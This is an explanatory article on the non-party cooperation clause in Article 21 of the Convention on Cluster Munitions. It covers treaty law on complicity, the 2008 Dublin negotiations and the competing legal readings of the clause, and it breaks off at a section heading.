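# Non-party cooperation clauses in arms control treaties and their effect on compliance

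## What is a non-party cooperation clause, and why would a ban need one?

A non-party cooperation clause is a provision in an arms control treaty that lets its parties keep cooperating militarily with states outside the treaty, even though those states may still use the banned weapon. A party is a state that the treaty legally binds, usually because the state has ratified or acceded to it. Every other state is a non-party, including one that has signed but not ratified. The clearest example is Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which was adopted in Dublin in May 2008 and entered into force in August 2010. Governments and campaigners disagree about whether the clause weakens compliance by leading parties to do things that their treaty duties rule out. Negotiators of an international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would face the same question if some of the countries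 developing AI stayed outside the agreement.

Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter small explosives over a wide area. Many of these fail to go off on impact and can kill or injure people years later, as landmines do. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). The convention had 112 parties by September 2026, and there has been no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. The governments that Human Rights Watch names as users between mid-2025 and mid-2026 (Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine) are all non-parties. The United States, NATO's strongest member, is also a non-party, although most of the alliance has renounced the weapons by joining. The Reiss Center on Law and Security (2024) counted 23 NATO members among the parties in April 2024, and Lithuania has since withdrawn.

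### A British officer in a Saudi headquarters

In the war in Yemen, Britain, a party since 2010, worked with non-parties under an arrangement looser than a joint command. Saudi Arabia led a ten-country coalition against Houthi forces, and none of the coalition's members was a party. Britain kept a very small number of liaison officers in Saudi headquarters. Some of them observed coalition air operations from the Saudi Air Operations Centre while remaining under British command, according to an answer published by the UK Parliament, *Question to the Ministry of Defence*. Ministers said in reply to a *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office* that the officers took no part in selecting targets or directing strikes. In October 2016 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, said in answer to a *Parliamentary Written Question* (2016) that Britain was not a member of the coalition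 and that no Royal Air Force aircraft flew in its operations.

Ministers acknowledged in reply to another *Question to the Ministry of Defence* that the coalition had used cluster munitions, since the Saudis had confirmed it publicly, but assessed that none of the weapons had come from Britain. That assessment was wrong. Fallon told the House of Commons on 19 December 2016 that the coalition had dropped a limited number of BL755 cluster bombs, which Britain had exported in the 1980s (Hansard, *Monday 19th December 2016*, 2016). The coalition maintained that it had struck a legitimate military target and had broken no law, and Saudi Arabia undertook not to use the BL755 again. When a member of Parliament asked whether British personnel had helped the Saudis to use or maintain their cluster munitions, Fallon replied that none had taken part in storing, transporting, maintaining or deploying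 them.

Fallon's answer depends on a distinction between using a weapon, helping an ally to use it, and working or fighting beside that ally. If a British pilot had dropped a BL755, Britain would have used a cluster munition and broken the convention outright. If British technicians had serviced the bombs for a Saudi pilot to drop, Britain would have helped an ally use them. An officer who only observes air operations does neither, nor does a pilot who flies separate missions in the same campaign with lawful weapons.

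Helping with a banned act is hard to distinguish from merely taking part in a joint operation inside a headquarters, where much of the work is planning and passing on information. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), define assistance as any act or omission that proximately contributes to a banned activity. They say this includes planning an ally's cluster munition attack, agreeing to rules of engagement that allow one, and guarding or moving the ally's stocks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its position paper *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012), objects to officers ordering the use of the weapon but distinguishes this from passing an order down a chain of command. A soldier might also call for an air strike without knowing what the ally's aircraft will drop. Virgil Wiebe,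 in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee published on openparliament.ca, argued that soldiers should be free to make such a call, provided they do not control the tactical decisions that follow. These are views about where the line should fall, and the convention itself does not define "assist".

### Why the ally's use may be lawful

The Saudi defence relied partly on a basic rule of treaty law. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state, meaning a state that is not a party, without its consent. Article 35 requires a third state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. The commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), on the almost identical article in a later convention, treats the rule as a fundamental principle of international law. A treaty banning cluster munitions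 therefore does not by itself bind Saudi Arabia or the United States, however many other states join it.

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is still a non-party, but Article 18 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This duty is much narrower than the treaty's full set of prohibitions.

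Customary international law, which grows out of the general practice of states, also binds non-parties. As the ICRC points out, it requires every side in a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only military objectives. This explains why the coalition stressed the nature of its target as well as its non-party status. A treaty rule can become custom, as Article 38 of the Vienna Convention recognises, and campaigners hope that a large membership will help the cluster munition ban do so. Until it does, a non-party can lawfully drop a cluster bomb on a military target if it respects the general rules on attacks.

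### Why the general rule on complicity does little

International law has a general rule against helping another state break the law. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, set out this rule in Article 16 of its articles on state responsibility and explained it in a commentary, *State responsibility* (2001). A state that aids another state's internationally wrongful act is itself responsible if it knows the circumstances and if the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. According to the commentary, the helper must also intend to facilitate the act. A significant contribution is enough, even if it was not essential.

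Suppose that a British officer, contrary to what ministers reported, had knowingly helped to plan a Saudi cluster munition strike on a military target. Britain would have known the circumstances, and the strike would have been wrongful if Britain had carried it out. But Article 16 also requires a wrongful act by Saudi Arabia, and this strike would not qualify because Saudi Arabia owed no duty under the convention. The International Law Commission limits the rule to obligations that bind both states, and it connects this limit with Article 34 of the Vienna Convention. Without the limit, the law of complicity would indirectly extend a treaty to states that never joined it.

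A state's responsibility for helping an ally can depend on whether the ally's act was lawful. In 1986, Britain allowed American aircraft to fly from British bases to bomb targets in Libya, and Libya held Britain partly responsible. According to the International Law Commission, the British government did not dispute that it had provided the bases, but argued that the American raid was lawful self-defence.

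Article 16 could apply if the ally's strike broke a rule that binds both states, for instance if the ally bombed a village indiscriminately. Even then, the wrong would be the attack on civilians, so Article 16 would not cover a party that had helped with a carefully aimed cluster strike.

The convention's own assistance ban fills this gap. Under Article 1(1)(c), printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2011), each party promises never to help, encourage or persuade anyone to carry out "any activity prohibited to a State Party". The test is whether the party itself would be forbidden to do what the ally does. A British officer who helped a Saudi crew to drop a cluster bomb could therefore put Britain in breach even though Saudi Arabia had broken no rule of its own. The International Law Commission recognises that specific bans of this kind apply independently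 of the general rule.

### What the clause adds

An assistance ban this broad creates a problem for states with allies outside the treaty. The ICRC reports that several governments raised it during the negotiations as a question of interoperability, the ability of different states' armed forces to plan and operate together. They feared that routine activities in combined operations might count as assistance. Individuals could also be liable, because Article 9 of the convention requires each party to impose criminal penalties for prohibited acts by people under its jurisdiction. An officer could in principle be prosecuted at home for work done at a coalition headquarters.

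Article 21 addresses this by allowing parties, their military personnel and their nationals to take part in military cooperation and operations with non-parties that might do what the convention bans. The ICRC describes this assurance as critical to a limited number of states' willingness to sign and ratify. The British government still relies on the article. In June 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that British forces had operated alongside non-parties since 2010, including in combat, in line with Article 21 (Hansard, *Cluster Munitions Convention*, 2025).

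A ban may not need such a clause. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic point to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which has a comparable ban on assistance. Many of its parties have fought alongside the United States, which has not joined, and the two organisations maintain that those parties did not violate the ban. On their reading, Article 21 only confirms that taking part in a joint operation is lawful and leaves the assistance ban fully in force. If they are right, the clause gives some governments the reassurance they wanted before joining. If the clause also excuses conduct that would otherwise count as assistance, it needs a stronger justification.

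### Older treaties that lapsed

Some earlier treaties did not bind their parties in wars that involved a non-party. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, but only in wars between its parties, and the ban ended as soon as a non-party joined either side. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, like others adopted at the same conference, applied only if every state in the war was a party. Lawyers call such a provision a general participation clause. Under such a clause, an officer doesn't have to worry about assisting a non-party ally, because the ban does not apply in that war.

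The drawback was that a single outsider could release everyone else from the treaty. Serbia had not ratified the 1907 land warfare convention, so on a strict reading the convention did not apply to the First World War. The Nuremberg tribunal faced the same objection after the Second World War and answered that the convention's rules had become customary law by 1939.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, had a similar effect because of reservations. A reservation is a statement in which a state excludes or changes how part of a treaty applies to it. France, Britain and several other states declared that the protocol would bind them only towards other parties, and would cease to bind them towards any enemy whose forces or allies used the banned weapons. For these states, the protocol amounted to a promise not to use the weapons first against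 another party.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions rules out both options. Its prohibitions apply under any circumstances, whoever else is fighting, and Article 19 forbids reservations. A party can withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is engaged in an armed conflict when the notice runs out, Article 20 keeps it in the treaty until the conflict ends. States that wanted room to work with non-party allies therefore had to get it written into the treaty itself, where it is open to every party. The resulting clause is also narrower than the old ones, because a party must still not use, make, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions when a non-party ally enters the war.

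### Five ways to treat outsiders

Modern treaties take at least five approaches to states that stay outside:

- Permit cooperation expressly. Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows joint military operations with non-parties that might use the weapon.
- Stay silent. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has no article on military cooperation with nuclear-armed allies.
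- Leave transit to each party, transit being the movement of another state's weapons through a party's land, waters or airspace. The 1985 Treaty of Rarotonga, which set up a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific, lets each party decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft that may be carrying nuclear weapons.
- Ban assistance to anyone. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to help anyone, in any way, to do what it prohibits.
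- Restrict dealings with non-parties. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer requires its parties to ban trade in those substances with states outside it.

A single treaty can combine several of these. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans assistance to anyone but also permits cooperation, and most of the argument about the convention comes from this combination. The nuclear weapons prohibition treaty also bans assistance but has no cooperation clause, so parties have to work out for themselves what the ban means for an alliance.

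The approaches also differ in who bears the burden when a state stays outside the treaty. A trade restriction harms the outsider, which loses suppliers and customers but can end the loss by joining. An assistance ban with no cooperation clause puts much of the burden on the party, which may have to keep its officers out of a headquarters or refuse an ally's request. A cooperation clause removes some of that burden, which makes joining easier for a state with allies outside the treaty but gives those allies less reason to follow.

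## How did the clause get into the Convention on Cluster Munitions?

The ban on assistance is forty years older than the cooperation clause. Its three verbs come from Article I of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear-armed parties promise not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" other states to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Later treaties kept the verbs but broadened the rest of the wording.

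| Treaty | Whom parties must not assist | In doing what |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | "any non-nuclear-weapon State" | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons, or gaining control over them |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | "any State, group of States or international organizations" | Making or acquiring the agents, weapons and equipment that the treaty bans |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | "anyone" | "any activity prohibited to a State Party" |
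| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | "anyone" | "any activity prohibited to a State Party" |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | "anyone" | "any activity prohibited to a State Party" |

States wrote the two older provisions to stop weapons from spreading. Neither provision covers help with using a weapon that an ally already has, and Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not stop one nuclear-armed party from helping another to build its own. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans both kinds of help, so a party that helped any ally to fire a chemical shell would break it. This caused American allies little difficulty, because the United States ratified the convention in 1997 and took on the same duties.

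Later that year, the Mine Ban Treaty used the same wording as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but this time the United States did not join. Its allies had now promised not to help anyone use a weapon that their most important military partner kept. The Convention on Cluster Munitions repeats the promise but omits the words "in any way", which are in both earlier treaties.

### How allies managed under the Mine Ban Treaty

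The Mine Ban Treaty has no cooperation clause and allows no reservations. Several allies of the United States therefore made interpretive declarations, which formally state how a country understands a provision without claiming to change it. Canada declared that taking part in a lawful operation with non-party forces that used mines would not, by itself, count as assistance. Britain's declaration also covered taking part in planning such operations, and the Czech Republic made a similar one.

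Australia went furthest, reading "assist" as actual and direct physical participation in a banned activity. Under this reading, its forces could guard a non-party's soldiers who were laying mines. Australia also declared that "use" did not include benefiting indirectly or incidentally from mines laid by others.

Many other parties set stricter limits. According to Human Rights Watch, they agreed that in joint operations a party may not help to plan mine use, accept rules of engagement that permit it, or request it. They also agreed that a party may not knowingly gain a military benefit from an ally's mines, or provide security, storage or transport for them. The limits on military benefit and security are hard to reconcile with Australia's declaration.

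The parties discussed the matter for years but never settled it formally. Campaigners urged them to agree on a common reading at their first review conference in 2004, without success. Human Rights Watch (2007) nevertheless told a meeting in Geneva that an understanding was emerging as more states made their views known. The Monitor (2005), the research arm of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, counted 36 parties that had promised not to take part in planning or carrying out activities related to mine use in joint operations. The Monitor (2009) later counted 43.

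These figures overstate the agreement. The Monitor (2004) listed both Australia and Britain, but they were among six states on the list that understood the promise to cover only "active" or "direct" participation. Each state interpreted those words differently.

The war in Afghanistan did little to test these differences. Britain, Canada, Australia and many other parties fought there beside American forces, but the United States has acknowledged using only one antipersonnel mine munition in that war, in 2002. By contrast, American aircraft dropped more than 1,200 cluster bombs in the first six months. The Mine Ban Treaty's record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a ban can work without a clause. The United States had almost stopped using antipersonnel mines, and nobody could assume it would do the same with cluster munitions.

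### The road to Dublin

In February 2007, Norway started the talks that led to the cluster munition ban. Governments had just failed to agree on negotiations within the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the usual forum, where several major military powers opposed a ban. The states that met in Oslo committed to concluding a treaty by 2008 that would prohibit cluster munitions causing "unacceptable harm to civilians". The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008) lists the later meetings of this Oslo Process, in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, before the final negotiation in Dublin from 19 to 30 May 2008.

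*Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (Borrie, 2012) gives the fullest account of the process. Borrie attended the meetings and interviewed nearly 90 people. The organisers based their first discussion text, for Lima, largely on the Mine Ban Treaty. The draft that went to Dublin still banned assistance and had no article on relations with non-parties.

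Two loose camps had formed by then. About 15 states, mostly American allies and many with cluster munitions, called themselves the Like-minded. They wanted exemptions for some weapons, a transition period during which parties could keep using banned ones, and protection for joint operations. A much larger number of mainly developing countries, several with unexploded submunitions on their land, wanted no exceptions. The organisers privately nicknamed them the Teetotals.

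At Wellington in February 2008, interoperability overtook the definition of a cluster munition as the most contentious issue. Australia, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and seven other states circulated a paper on it. They asked what "assist, encourage or induce" would mean for countries whose troops depended on American fire support.

Supporters of a clause also had to explain why cluster munitions needed one when landmines had not. Disarmament Insight, a blog that Borrie and two other observers wrote from the talks, gave their reasons in a reply to a reader. Supporters argued that non-parties were more likely to use cluster munitions than mines. Soldiers usually plan a minefield well in advance, so an ally has time to object or decline to take part. But when a party's troops come under attack and call for air or artillery support, the only available aircraft may carry nothing but cluster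 munitions, which can arrive within minutes.

The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups with observer status at the talks, replied that the draft did not forbid mere participation in joint operations. Governments that wanted reassurance could issue national declarations, as they had for landmines. But a declaration states only one government's view and does not bind other parties, so an ally that feared legal challenge had some reason to want more. The air support example, however, does not justify protecting a staff officer who helps plan a cluster munition strike.

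### What the leaked cables show

The United States took no part in the Oslo Process but lobbied the states that did. Much of the evidence comes from State Department cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010 and 2011. The Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011) counted 57 cables, from 24 locations, that dealt with American concerns about the process.

During 2007, American embassies gave allies a paper titled "Potential Effects of Criminalizing NATO Interoperability". According to Borrie, the paper that Australia and others presented at Wellington drew heavily on an American memo of the previous October. Cables from early 2008 record further conversations about the issue in Canberra and Tokyo.

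According to the cables, American diplomats raised concerns with officials in Ottawa in March 2008 about treaty language that Canada had suggested at Wellington, and were unhappy with the explanations. The embassy speculated that the head of the Canadian delegation, Earl Turcotte, might be trying to "burnish his own credentials" with campaigners at the expense of agreed Canadian interests. Shortly before Dublin, the embassy reported that Canada had moved closer to the American position, and recommended that an expert speak to the Canadians privately at a briefing on 13 May. Turcotte went on to take one of the hardest lines at the conference. Borrie concludes that the approach worked, though the cables cannot show whether Canada would have acted differently without it.

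The United States also seems to have warned of problems without proposing a solution. Australia, Canada and Ireland all asked what treaty language would satisfy it, and Borrie found no answer in the cables he could read, though he acknowledges there may have been one. In public, a State Department official warned that "cooperation within NATO is in the crosshairs of the Oslo treaty". Two days into the Dublin talks, officials in Washington claimed that the draft would even stop American forces from delivering humanitarian aid.

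Borrie takes this as support for the view that the United States manufactured the issue to slow its allies' progress towards a ban, although he calls the finding tentative. The cables establish sustained pressure, but they are weaker evidence that the United States invented the issue, because Australia, Britain and Canada had raised the same concern about landmines in their own declarations roughly a decade earlier. The lobbying seems to have turned a matter that allies had once handled with a paragraph of legal interpretation into a condition for joining the convention.

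### Ten days of drafting

At the Dublin Diplomatic Conference, 107 states took part and another 20 observed. On the first afternoon, Britain, Japan, Denmark, Finland, Canada, the Czech Republic, Australia, Germany, Italy and Lithuania all pressed for a solution on cooperation with non-parties, according to the conference's *Summary Record of First Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008). Most of them wanted it in the treaty text. Britain warned that states would not sign an agreement that put their participation in United Nations peacekeeping at risk. Australia said that non-parties would keep making and using cluster munitions for some time. Indonesia, Costa Rica and Guatemala were content with the draft as it stood, and Zambia asked whether a clause would in effect allow states to use the weapon.

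The conference president, Irish diplomat Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, needed someone to broker a text. Norway wanted the job, but Borrie reports that the Irish thought American allies would not accept Norway in the role, because it disagreed with its NATO partners on the issue. The Irish chose Christine Schraner Burgener of Switzerland, a neutral country that belonged to the Like-minded group but did not share the group's strong concerns about joint operations.

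After one open session, she worked with a group of 22 people or fewer, in which military lawyers from Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain did much of the talking. Delegations outside the room resented this. In the talks on defining cluster munitions, by contrast, campaigners and the Red Cross could question every proposed exemption in front of all the delegations.

Her group first considered adding a provision to Article 1, which contains the treaty's prohibitions. Campaigners and states such as Austria, Jamaica and Zambia resisted anything that might weaken that article, and the allies did not want to appear to weaken it. By Friday 23 May the group had agreed on a separate article. The conference's *Summary Record of Ninth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) notes broad support for its first two paragraphs, which in the adopted treaty oblige parties to encourage outsiders to join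 and to discourage them from using cluster munitions. The dispute was over the third and fourth paragraphs, on military cooperation and its limits.

At the time, Disarmament Insight's *Dublin* (2008) described two permissions in the draft third paragraph. A party could "host" non-parties, whose bases on its territory might contain cluster munitions. It could also join their military operations, provided it did not have "effective control" over any use of cluster munitions in a specific operation.

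Latin American states led the opposition when all the delegations debated the draft on Monday 26 May. The conference's *Summary Record of Tenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) sets out their reasons:

- Argentina objected that the allies had originally asked for relief only from the assistance ban, whereas the draft referred to all the prohibitions in Article 1.
- Mexico maintained that interoperability had no place in the convention.
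- Venezuela feared two classes of party, one complying at once and the other still relying in effect on cluster munitions.
- Honduras, Guatemala and Uruguay also objected.

Zambia, speaking for African states, disliked the idea but treated it as part of a compromise and proposed changes to the wording. Britain accepted that others saw the draft as widening the exception, and it wanted the meaning of "assist" made clearer. Australia objected to the fourth paragraph, which would have barred parties from expressly requesting the use of cluster munitions, because it thought the bar might cause problems during operations. The adopted text keeps that bar but limits it to cases where the choice of munitions is within the party's "exclusive control". It drops the "effective control" condition on joining an operation.

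The hosting of foreign bases was the hardest point. Britain hosted American bases on its territory, including Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, and was legally responsible for them even though American forces ran them. France had no American bases, and Germany did not exercise legal jurisdiction over those on its soil. Many delegations saw the hosting provision as an escape clause written for the United States.

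Schraner Burgener's revised text of Tuesday 27 May left out hosting, and O'Ceallaigh took over the negotiation. He and his team held more than 30 private meetings that afternoon and evening. Late that night Britain indicated that it would drop its demand for hosting language. Hours later Gordon Brown, the prime minister, announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those its forces still had in service.

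O'Ceallaigh presented a complete treaty on Wednesday morning. He had added "and operations" to Schraner Burgener's third paragraph, so that parties could engage in "military cooperation and operations" with non-parties. Both camps were disappointed, though each got something it wanted. The treaty had no transition period and banned almost every cluster munition then in use, but its definition excluded a few advanced weapons whose submunitions detect and attack single targets.

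The Cluster Munition Coalition made a last attempt to narrow the clause. The third paragraph begins "Notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", and the coalition wanted to replace "Notwithstanding" with "Without prejudice to" so that the prohibitions would clearly take precedence. It also wanted the paragraph to refer only to the assistance ban. Its representatives put this to O'Ceallaigh at a meeting with the heads of the British and Canadian delegations. They had expected the two heads to be flexible, but both refused. Turcotte later told Borrie that the existing text "was essentially a red line for Canada".

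O'Ceallaigh declared that he would accept no more changes, for fear that the agreement would collapse. On his way to the final meeting he made an exception for Lebanon, which wanted one word strengthened in the article on clearing unexploded submunitions. Zambia then endorsed the package on behalf of the African states and warned that they would reconsider if anyone reopened it. The conference agreed to the text that evening without a vote and formally adopted it on Friday 30 May.

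### Price of membership or gift to an outsider?

Supporters of the clause describe it as a concession needed to bring American allies into the treaty. The delegate of the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia made this case on 26 May, saying that the provision would let states that were politically willing to join keep up practical cooperation with those that were not, and that it was not meant as a loophole. Peru was happy with the original Article 1 but thought a clear provision would help secure other states' agreement.

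The voting rules help explain why this argument mattered. If states tried and failed to reach general agreement, two-thirds of those voting could decide a matter of substance. The Like-minded states, about fifteen in number, could not have blocked a treaty on their own, so their leverage was the threat to stay outside it. By the second week, the Irish team believed that it could get a treaty without Britain, but also that a British refusal would make it harder for other allies with stockpiles to join.

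Critics regard the clause as a concession to the United States, which did not attend the conference. The Cluster Munition Coalition told the conference that the real concern was joint operations with the United States, and that other states should not negotiate on its behalf. Disarmament Insight (2008) reported that once the text was settled, the coalition called Article 21 a "stain in the fine fabric of the text". Swissinfo's *Swiss welcome cluster bomb ban* also presented the clause as a concession to the United States and other users of cluster munitions, made under pressure from NATO countries.

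The two accounts are compatible, since the allies wanted the clause because of their ties to a non-party. They differ on whether those allies would have joined without it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Australia, Britain and Canada had all joined the Mine Ban Treaty with only declarations. Britain insisted on hosting language almost to the end, then gave it up and joined anyway. Borrie suspects that it had in effect decided to join during the first week and was holding out for the best terms it could get. But nobody tested Canada's red line, and cluster munitions posed a more pressing problem for joint operations than mines had.

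Some assurance about joint operations was therefore probably justified as a way to get allies to join. The case for the broad wording is weaker. The coalition's last proposal would still have let parties fight alongside non-parties. O'Ceallaigh rejected it because two delegations objected and time had run out, though no one had shown that allies would refuse to join on those terms.

Because the negotiations ended quickly, states also had different ideas of what they had agreed to. Iceland said on the day of adoption that the third paragraph did not entitle parties to avoid their specific obligations. Canada said in 2011 that it had accepted the text on the understanding that the fourth paragraph lists everything a party must not do in joint operations. Turcotte, who had defended the wording in Dublin on instructions from Ottawa, resigned from the Canadian foreign ministry that year. According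 to The Monitor, he believed that his government's draft law would use the clause to let Canada "aid and abet" the continued use of cluster bombs.

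## What does Article 21 of the convention allow and forbid?

Most of the disagreement about Article 21 concerns how it fits with the convention's ban on assistance. In Article 1(1)(c), each party promises "never under any circumstances" to "assist, encourage or induce anyone" to do anything the convention forbids parties to do. The first two paragraphs of Article 21 give parties duties towards non-parties, the third permits military cooperation with them, and the fourth lists acts that remain forbidden. Human Rights Watch (2011) noted general agreement that parties must promote the convention and discourage the use of cluster munitions, and that they may take part in joint operations with non-parties. Governments disagree about how much a party may do for an ally during these operations.

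### The four paragraphs

Paragraph 1 obliges each party to encourage non-parties to join, "with the goal of attracting the adherence of all States". It sets no deadline or method.

Under paragraph 2, a party must notify the governments of non-parties it cooperates with of its obligations under the convention. It must also promote the convention's norms and "make its best efforts to discourage" non-parties from using cluster munitions. Because the party only has to try, an ally's use of the weapon does not by itself put the party in breach. The duty to discourage covers only use. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026), prepared for a conference of the parties that September, goes further than the text of paragraph 2 by referring to an obligation to discourage production, stockpiling and transfer as well, "in every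 possible way".

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic recommend that parties notify both political and military authorities, and repeat the message before an operation, while planning it and while carrying it out. An ally that knows a party's limits is less likely to propose a plan that would break them. Human Rights Watch's *Staying True to the Ban on Cluster Munitions* (2009) goes further, arguing that a party must find out whether an ally intends to use cluster munitions and discourage their use at every stage, "including by withholding assistance". On that view, paragraph 2 would forbid much of what the assistance ban forbids.

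At least six earlier treaties ban assistance, and according to Human Rights Watch none of them has comparable duties towards states that have not joined. Other parties cannot easily check whether a government fulfils the duties in Article 21, because Article 7 does not require annual reports to cover them. In June 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether Britain had formally made such representations to some of its closest allies. According to Hansard, the minister answered "Absolutely; we are committed to it", but did not name any ally.

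Under paragraph 3, parties and "their military personnel or nationals" may engage in "military cooperation and operations" with non-parties that "might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party". This permission applies "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", but the cooperation must be "in accordance with international law". The mention of personnel and nationals matters because individuals can face prosecution at home. The permission covers cooperation with states only, whereas the assistance ban applies to help given to "anyone", so a party that helps a rebel group to use cluster munitions cannot rely on paragraph 3.

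Paragraph 4 provides that nothing in paragraph 3 "shall authorise" a party:

- to develop, produce or otherwise acquire cluster munitions;
- "to itself stockpile or transfer" them;
- "to itself use" them;
- to "expressly request" their use where the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control".

A Canadian military lawyer explained the last item to a parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. In the lawyer's example, a Canadian forward air controller, a soldier on the ground who directs aircraft to targets, calls for air support and specifies only the effect needed. An ally's aircraft arrives, and the pilot says it is carrying cluster munitions and asks for authorisation. If the controller agrees, that counts as an express request, even if the controller never says "cluster munitions". But the ally chose the weapon when it armed the aircraft, so the choice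 was never within Canada's exclusive control. The same can happen with artillery, when a soldier sees from the first round what the ally is firing and sends corrected coordinates.

Paragraph 4 does not mention assistance, and it covers encouraging and inducing only in the form of an express request. The two readings of the article differ over what these omissions mean.

### Paragraph 3 as an exception

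Canada and some other American allies read paragraph 3 as an exception to the assistance ban. Their argument has four premises:

1. Ordinary coalition work, such as planning or supplying fuel, can amount to assisting an ally's use of cluster munitions.
2. "Notwithstanding" gives paragraph 3 priority over everything in Article 1, including the assistance ban.
3. "Military cooperation and operations" covers this ordinary work, even when it contributes to a cluster munition strike.
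4. The list in paragraph 4 is complete, so paragraph 3 permits any form of cooperation that is not on it.

If all four are true, a party may knowingly help an ally carry out a cluster munition strike, as long as it avoids the listed acts. Some of the governments that pressed for the clause told Human Rights Watch informally that they regarded even deliberate assistance as lawful in joint operations.

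Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires a good-faith reading of a treaty's words in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. "Notwithstanding" ordinarily means "despite", which favours the exception reading. Two provisions in Article 3 of the convention open with the same words as Article 21(3). They let parties keep a small number of cluster munitions for purposes such as clearance training, and transfer cluster munitions to another party for destruction. Article 1 would otherwise forbid both, so in Article 3 the word introduces real exceptions. If taking part in a joint operation could never breach Article 1, there would be little reason to begin Article 21(3) the same way.

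The repeated "itself" in paragraph 4 also supports this reading, because it suggests a contrast between what a party does and what it helps others to do. The item on requests is stronger evidence, since it applies only when the party has exclusive control over the choice of weapon. Asking an ally to drop cluster munitions would normally count as inducing it to do so, whoever controls that choice. If the ban on inducing still applied in full, the drafters would have had no reason for this limit. According to the Canadian lawyer, they chose it deliberately, to protect soldiers who call for support, so it counts as evidence even if paragraph 4 only gives examples.

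The weakest premise is that paragraph 3 authorises everything paragraph 4 does not exclude. That does not follow from paragraph 4, which only lists things that paragraph 3 does not authorise. The list also omits "retain", which Article 1 bans separately from stockpiling, and it would be odd to conclude that a party may keep its own cluster munitions for training with allies. The obvious reply is that keeping them is not "military cooperation", but then the meaning of that phrase also limits what paragraph 3 permits.

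The comparison with Article 3 also helps this side less than it seems to. Article 3 names the acts it exempts, such as retention and transfer, and says that each "is permitted". Paragraph 3 of Article 21 names only cooperation and operations. The drafters did not write that assistance in joint operations "is permitted", although they could have.

### Paragraph 3 as a clarification

Human Rights Watch, the Cluster Munition Coalition and a number of governments read paragraph 3 as a clarification. Their premises are:

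1. A party does not assist an ally's use of cluster munitions merely by taking part in a joint operation with it.
2. Paragraph 3 confirms this and permits nothing more.
3. Paragraph 4 gives examples of acts that remain forbidden.
4. Paragraph 2 obliges parties to discourage use, so the same article cannot also allow them to help with it.

On this reading, the assistance ban applies in a joint operation exactly as it does elsewhere.

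The wording of Article 1 supports the reading that its ban on assistance still applies during joint operations. "Never under any circumstances" makes no obvious exception for them, and nothing in the article limits "assist" to direct or active help. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic also rely on the phrase "in accordance with international law" in paragraph 3 of Article 21, which they take to include the Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation. That argument adds little, because those rules would apply anyway. The phrase more plausibly keeps other law in force, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks, so that a party cannot use Article 21 to justify helping with such an attack.

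The word "notwithstanding" is the main difficulty for the reading of paragraph 3 as a clarification, because on that reading the paragraph has nothing to override. One answer is that the word is there for reassurance. According to Human Rights Watch, the governments that wanted the clause said they needed to protect their troops from unfair prosecution for accidental assistance, and a clause can remove doubt about such cases. But Human Rights Watch defines assistance as any proximate contribution to a banned activity, which could include much accidental help. On that definition, a clause that protects soldiers from liability for accidents is to some extent an exception to the ban on assistance. The clarification reading is more convincing if assistance is defined more narrowly than Human Rights Watch, its main advocate, proposes.

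The argument from paragraph 2 is better. Human Rights Watch points out that if the list of prohibited acts in paragraph 4 were complete, parties could also "encourage" an ally to use cluster munitions, even though paragraph 2 requires them to discourage it. Supporters of the exception reading can reply that paragraph 3 overrides only Article 1, so paragraph 2 still forbids encouragement. That reply seems correct, but it means giving up the claim that paragraph 4 contains the only limits on cooperation. If paragraph 2 rules out encouraging a strike, it may also rule out deliberately helping with one.

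Ireland, which presided over the negotiations, said in a 2009 statement that Human Rights Watch quotes that "any deliberate assistance" with a prohibited act would be inconsistent with the duty to make best efforts to discourage use. Ireland therefore rejects an argument that governments might make, that they can help an ally after trying and failing to dissuade it.

### Purpose, drafting record and later practice

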